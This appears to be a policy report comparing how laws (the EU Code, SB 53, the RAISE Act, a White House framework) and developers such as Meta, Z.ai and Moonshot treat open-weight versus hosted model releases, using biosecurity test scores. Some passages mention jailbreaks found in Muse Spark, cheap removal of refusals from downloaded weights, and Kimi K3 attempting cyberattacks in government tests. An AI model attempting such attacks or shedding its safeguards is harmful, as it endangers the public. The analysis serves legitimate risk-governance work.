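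The developer must publish a report about a new model before or when it deploys it, whether the release is open or hosted. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it reviews its safeguards before deployment. The law does not set those thresholds or specify a capability at which a developer has to stop. Its security provision, like the EU Code's, covers only unreleased weights.

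SB 53 could still affect open release indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework requires it to test a model by fine-tuning it before publishing the weights, as Meta's does for cybersecurity, skipping that test could break the law. But SB 53 doesn't require a special test for open weights if the company's framework doesn't promise one.

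The law also uses a firmer baseline than the EU's security exemption. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer can't use this exclusion by pointing to a rival's open model.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version also counted making a model available for modification and copying as deployment. It would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Like the EU Code, the ban would have applied the same rule to both forms of release but restricted open release more in practice. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing on amendments that removed the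 ban and brought the law close to California's. Both laws mainly require large developers to disclose how they manage risk and to report serious incidents, whichever form of release they choose.

### The White House testing framework

In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release. Shein (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* that the review would assess whether a model has "advanced cyber capabilities" and should count as a "covered frontier model".

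Officials described the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese-developed open-weight AI models from govt safety testing* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says they told the companies that the government would not test Chinese open-weight models under it. That appears to be correct, but American open models are excluded too, because the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites several people briefed on the meetings. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) confirms that open-weight models were exempt at the time and adds that officials were considering whether to include them.

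Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework or its thresholds, so nobody outside the process can check the wording. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, and the tests behind that decision may be classified.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. The exemption from review matters more than this statement, because a review before release is the last chance to keep dangerous weights private.

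The exemption doesn't stop the government from testing open models in other ways, as CAISI did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

### Which rules are stricter on open release

| Rule | Legal force | Effect on open release compared with hosting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models without systemic risk | Binding | Looser, with less documentation |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Binding | Neutral, with no open-source exemption |
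| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Stricter on safeguards, but the security duty ends at publication |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Voluntary | Stricter, through tests at each level of access and a larger margin |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Binding | Neutral, except where a developer's own framework is stricter |
| White House framework | Voluntary | Looser, with no review of open models |

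Suppose a large American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 calculations. The model gives novices real help with biological weapons, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove its refusals. If the company has signed the EU Code, it could host the model behind good safeguards but could not justify publishing it. If it has not signed, it would have to satisfy the Act in some other way. California would require a report and compliance with the company's own framework, and the White House framework would not cover the open release. An American company that did not offer its models in Europe could therefore publish the weights without breaking any of these rules, if its own framework allowed it.

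## How developers have decided on real releases

Laws and company frameworks leave most decisions about open release to the developer. Meta made four of these decisions within about six months in 2026. It hosted Muse Spark, published a much smaller model called Muse Glimmer, published a later version of Muse Spark, and kept its newest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on its own servers.

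### Muse Spark on Meta's servers

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April through its AI app and website, with API access for selected customers. Meta had let people download its earlier Llama models, but not this one.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model High for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, because the tests could not rule out that it would materially contribute to an attack. Meta rated cybersecurity and loss of control as moderate or lower. It then added refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring for possible attackers. With these safeguards in place, Meta judged the risk of offering the model in the Meta AI app to be moderate or lower.

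Most of this protection depends on Meta's servers. The deployed system gave safe responses to 98 percent of the questions on BioTIER, above the 80 percent in Meta's framework example, but that result includes safeguards that a downloaded copy would lack. Outside testers also found a few working jailbreaks. Meta fixed most of them in the app before launch, but it could not have fixed them in weights people had already downloaded.

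Meta says in its launch post that it filtered the training data, a safeguard that would have stayed with the weights in an open release. But the model still had a lot of biology knowledge, scoring 49.7 percent on a difficult virology test, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The High rating is therefore enough to explain why Meta kept the weights private, but Meta also had a commercial reason. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* points out that Meta's enormous spending on AI infrastructure and talent must eventually start to pay for itself. Both reasons favored keeping the weights private, so we cannot tell from the decision which mattered more. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said at the time that the company planned to open later versions, so Meta did not regard the change as permanent.

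Meta also had evidence that could have supported publication on marginal-risk grounds. It compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the obstacles that usually stop real attackers. On biological threats, the best open model scored 56.3 percent and Muse Spark 50. On carrying out an operation, both scored 92. Muse Spark was clearly ahead only on chemical threats, with 66.7 percent against 53.3. Someone who cared only about added risk would have worried mainly about chemical threats, whereas Meta's High rating covered biological threats too.

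The cybersecurity rating is a weaker guide to open release. Meta's framework calls for harder tests once a model solves more than 75 percent of a set of hacking challenges within ten attempts. Muse Spark solved 65.4 percent on its first attempt, so it would probably have passed that threshold. It failed all ten scenarios in one harder test. But Meta reports these results for the model without further training in hacking, which its framework requires before such tests if the company plans to publish the weights.

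### Muse Glimmer and the smaller-model route

On 10 August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters distilled from Muse Spark. A compressed version fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

Meta wrote in its model card, which appears in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, that Glimmer was not a frontier model under its framework because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. This gap in the framework's definition could let Meta publish a model without first testing how dangerous an attacker could make it. Meta assessed Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas.

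Meta tested Glimmer itself only for the chemical and biological rating, and inferred the other two from Muse Spark's ratings. This inference is reasonable for comparing the two models as released, but Meta had rated Muse Spark for hosted use, and an attacker can train Glimmer further. The card mentions no test of a maliciously fine-tuned copy. The omission probably matters little for hacking, since such training added almost nothing to gpt-oss's hacking ability, though the result might differ for Glimmer.

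For biology and chemistry, Meta compared Glimmer with models that people could already download. The table combines those results with those from Meta's April report on Muse Spark, all as percentages.

| Test | Muse Spark (hosted) | Muse Glimmer (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Gemma 4 31B (open) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 54.4 | 41.5 | 58.9 | 50.6 | 48.0 |
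| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 55.7 | 52.3 | 59.6 | 54.0 | 64.3 |
| Virology (VCT) | 49.7 | 37.0 | 48.0 | 43.5 | 46.9 |
| Knowledge related to biological weapons (WMDP) | 88.4 | 86.5 | 89.1 | 85.9 | 90.1 |
| Knowledge related to chemical weapons (WMDP) | 85.6 | 75.2 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| Mistakes in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 87.3 | 80.2 | 81.9 | 75.8 | 89.9 |

Glimmer scored below Muse Spark and Kimi K3 on every test. Meta concluded that Glimmer was about as capable as other open models of its size and unlikely to enable new threats. In addition to this comparison, Meta ran its tests of the obstacles attackers would face and again rated the risk moderate or lower.

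The comparison with Kimi K3 is less reassuring about people who have only a home computer, because Kimi K3 is far too large to run on one. Among the three models of Glimmer's size that Meta compared, including Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, Glimmer was the best at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, by 4.4 percentage points. That is a small lead on one test, and Gemma did better in virology, so the result doesn't make the release look reckless. But it shows why a developer should compare a small model mainly with others that the same people can run.

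Meta also had competitive reasons to publish. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the release came with an essay by Mark Zuckerberg criticising American restrictions that he said helped foreign laboratories. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* mentions growing pressure from Chinese open models. Glimmer let Meta compete in the open market without giving away its strongest model, so the commercial and safety arguments again supported the same choice.

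### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

On the day it released Glimmer, Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in the next few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The resulting model, Muse Spark Open, came out more than nine weeks later, on 15 October, with 816 billion parameters.

Meta gave Muse Spark extra safety training because people can modify open weights and run them on their own, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) likewise describes the model as version 1.2, with added training for use outside Meta's controls. Meta said the model had passed release criteria based on the company's Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

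In April, Meta judged that the first Muse Spark needed safeguards for chemistry and biology, including monitoring that a downloaded copy would lack. By October, it was willing to publish a successor. Three changes could explain this, and each would have a different implication for the threshold.

The extra training may have made the difference. If it mainly taught the model to refuse, it would add little lasting protection, because people can cheaply undo refusals. The training would justify publication only if a copy of the model that skilled attackers had retrained stayed within Meta's limit.

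Publicly available models had also improved. By August, anyone with enough equipment could download Kimi K3, which averaged 70.3 percent on the six tests in the table, compared with 70.2 percent for the first Muse Spark. Kimi K3 scored higher on three tests and lower on the other three. On this evidence, publishing the first Muse Spark after Kimi K3 would have added much less biological knowledge to what was already public than publishing it in April. But version 1.2 may contain more of this knowledge than the first version.

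Or Meta may have changed its criteria. The company based its April and August ratings on its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and its October decision on a framework with a different name. If the later criteria allow more risk, the model could have passed without becoming any safer.

The scores of a retrained copy, along with the limit Meta applied, would help most in telling these explanations apart. Mint reports that the model passed, but not by how much or in what form Meta tested it. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) quotes Meta's claim of "strong safeguards", which gives neither detail.

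Muse Spark Open is also easy to run for its size. It works on two Apple desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, and companies including Groq and Together AI offered it through their own services. Kimi K3 scored higher on a programming test, 85 to 76.4 according to Arab 48, but it needs far more hardware. Even if Muse Spark Open is no more capable than Kimi K3, it may therefore let more people privately run a model with similar abilities.

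Meta made the opposite decision about Muse Wonder, which it had announced a few days earlier. According to *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Meta offers Muse Wonder through an API and a programming tool, and plans to use it in its assistant, Muse, starting with subscribers. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports that the larger Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on a widely used index of general ability, two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

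TechCentral.ie reports that Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance. This is the clearest statement that safety played some part, but he did not say how much each reason mattered. A free download could also draw away paying subscribers.

Routinely keeping the newest model closed is different from applying a capability threshold. Once Meta builds a better model than Muse Wonder, that routine will no longer be a reason to withhold Muse Wonder's weights, even though the model will be as dangerous as before. Meta would still have to apply its framework, and the next decision of this kind will be a better test of whether the framework can prevent a release that Meta has competitive reasons to make.

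### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai gave a more specific safety reason for delaying a release. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to give GLM-5.3 to selected security partners two weeks before publishing the weights, because the model was so good at hacking.

Z.ai planned to publish the same model after the delay, so the delay did not amount to a lower capability threshold. The announced schedule also did not depend on a test result, such as the share of serious flaws that the partners had repaired. With a fixed date, partners know how long they have, but if they find more flaws than they can repair in that time, the developer has to either postpone the release or publish the model before the repairs are finished.

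The plan resembles the staged access that Tse and colleagues recommend for yellow-zone models in a framework that Z.AI helped write and that came out three months later. Neither the model's abilities nor the range of people who could misuse it after publication would change in two weeks. Of the framework's four dimensions, only society's resilience could improve enough in that time to move GLM-5.3 into the green zone, where a developer may publish without restrictions.

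Two weeks is a short time for that. Suppose defenders need 30 days on average to find a flaw with the model and install a repair, with the same chance of finishing on any given day. The share that would finish within two weeks is:

1 − e^(−14/30) ≈ 37%

If the average were 90 days, the share would be 14 percent. The delay would help most if the selected partners maintained widely used software, since one repair could then protect millions of people. Hospitals and small companies that install updates slowly would benefit least.

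Two weeks is also a much smaller gap in capability than strong safeguards would justify. If harm doubles every 4 months, as in the earlier examples, a two-week gap would be right for a host whose safeguards stop only about 8 percent of the harm. That figure may be accurate for Z.ai's hosted service at the time of GLM-5.2. The main reason for such a host to delay open release is to give defenders time.

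Z.ai had commercial reasons to keep the delay short, since its business depends partly on a reputation for strong open models and a rival could release one at any time. Apart from good publicity, it had no obvious commercial reason to delay, so safety is a more credible explanation here than for Meta's closed models, where withholding the weights also protects a source of income.

### Similar scores, opposite decisions

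Meta put the first Muse Spark behind monitoring and other safeguards, while Moonshot published Kimi K3, which had nearly the same average score on the biology and chemistry tests. Meta's High rating for Muse Spark was also based on its tests of the obstacles attackers face. The Glimmer card has no Kimi K3 scores for those tests, so Meta might not have given Kimi K3 the same rating.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, its leading model, even though the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in government tests. If the company had a lower threshold for open release than for hosted deployment, Kimi K3 did not reach it.

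DeepSeek also openly released a leading model, V4-Pro. It had reported no safety evaluations for R1 the year before, so its decision to both host and publish a model does not necessarily mean that it tested both forms of release and found them equally safe. Commercial interest is enough to explain such a decision by a developer that mainly wants people to adopt its models.

Google, by contrast, releases its Gemma models openly and keeps its Gemini models hosted. Gemma 4 31B scored 3 to 14 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro on five of Meta's six tests and slightly higher on the sixth, molecular biology. The comparison is rough because the models were tested months apart and refusals may have lowered Gemini's scores. Meta left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its April comparison because of refusals.

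These results are consistent with Google having a lower threshold for open weights, but they don't show that it has one. A model with 31 billion parameters suits people who want to use their own hardware, and it will usually know less than a much larger hosted model. Google would have a reason to publish small models and sell access to large ones even if neither were dangerous. The difference in molecular biology also suggests that making the open model smaller doesn't reliably make it weaker than the hosted one in every dangerous ability.

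OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is a better documented case of a company publishing a weaker model than it hosts. Özcan and colleagues note that OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests. OpenAI published gpt-oss only after finding that a maliciously trained copy stayed below High, the capability level at which the company was already hosting ChatGPT agent.

Mistral's position is less clear. TechCentral.ie describes Mistral's trillion-parameter Large 4 as an attempt to challenge Chinese dominance among open-weight models. This commercial aim does not show what Mistral would do with a model it considered too dangerous to publish. Mistral came last of nine developers in the September safety ranking, so its hosted safeguards may be too weak to justify much difference between its thresholds for open release and hosted deployment.

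### How often the decisions differ

These releases involve six developers besides Mistral. The table describes what each one did, which may not match any threshold it had written down.

| Developer | Open release compared with hosting | How clear the safety reason is |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Published a small model and an older line, hosted its strongest models | Partly clear, since Wang cited both security and performance |
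| OpenAI | Published gpt-oss, hosted stronger models | Clear for gpt-oss, which OpenAI tested against its High threshold after malicious fine-tuning |
| Google | Published Gemma, hosted stronger Gemini models | Unclear, since model size and sales could explain the difference |
| Z.ai | Announced a two-week delay for the weights of GLM-5.3 | Clear, though the delay was short |
| Moonshot | Published its leading model, Kimi K3 | No safety reason for treating the two forms differently |
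| DeepSeek | Published a leading model, V4-Pro | No safety reason for treating the two forms differently |

Three of the six developers published less capable models than they hosted, one published the same model it hosted, but later, and two showed no clear difference. The three that held back their strongest models also earn the most from keeping them closed, and none of their frameworks sets a lower capability threshold for open weights than for hosted models. Only OpenAI's decision can be traced to a published test of what an attacker could do with the weights, and OpenAI did not disclose the exact threshold for passing.
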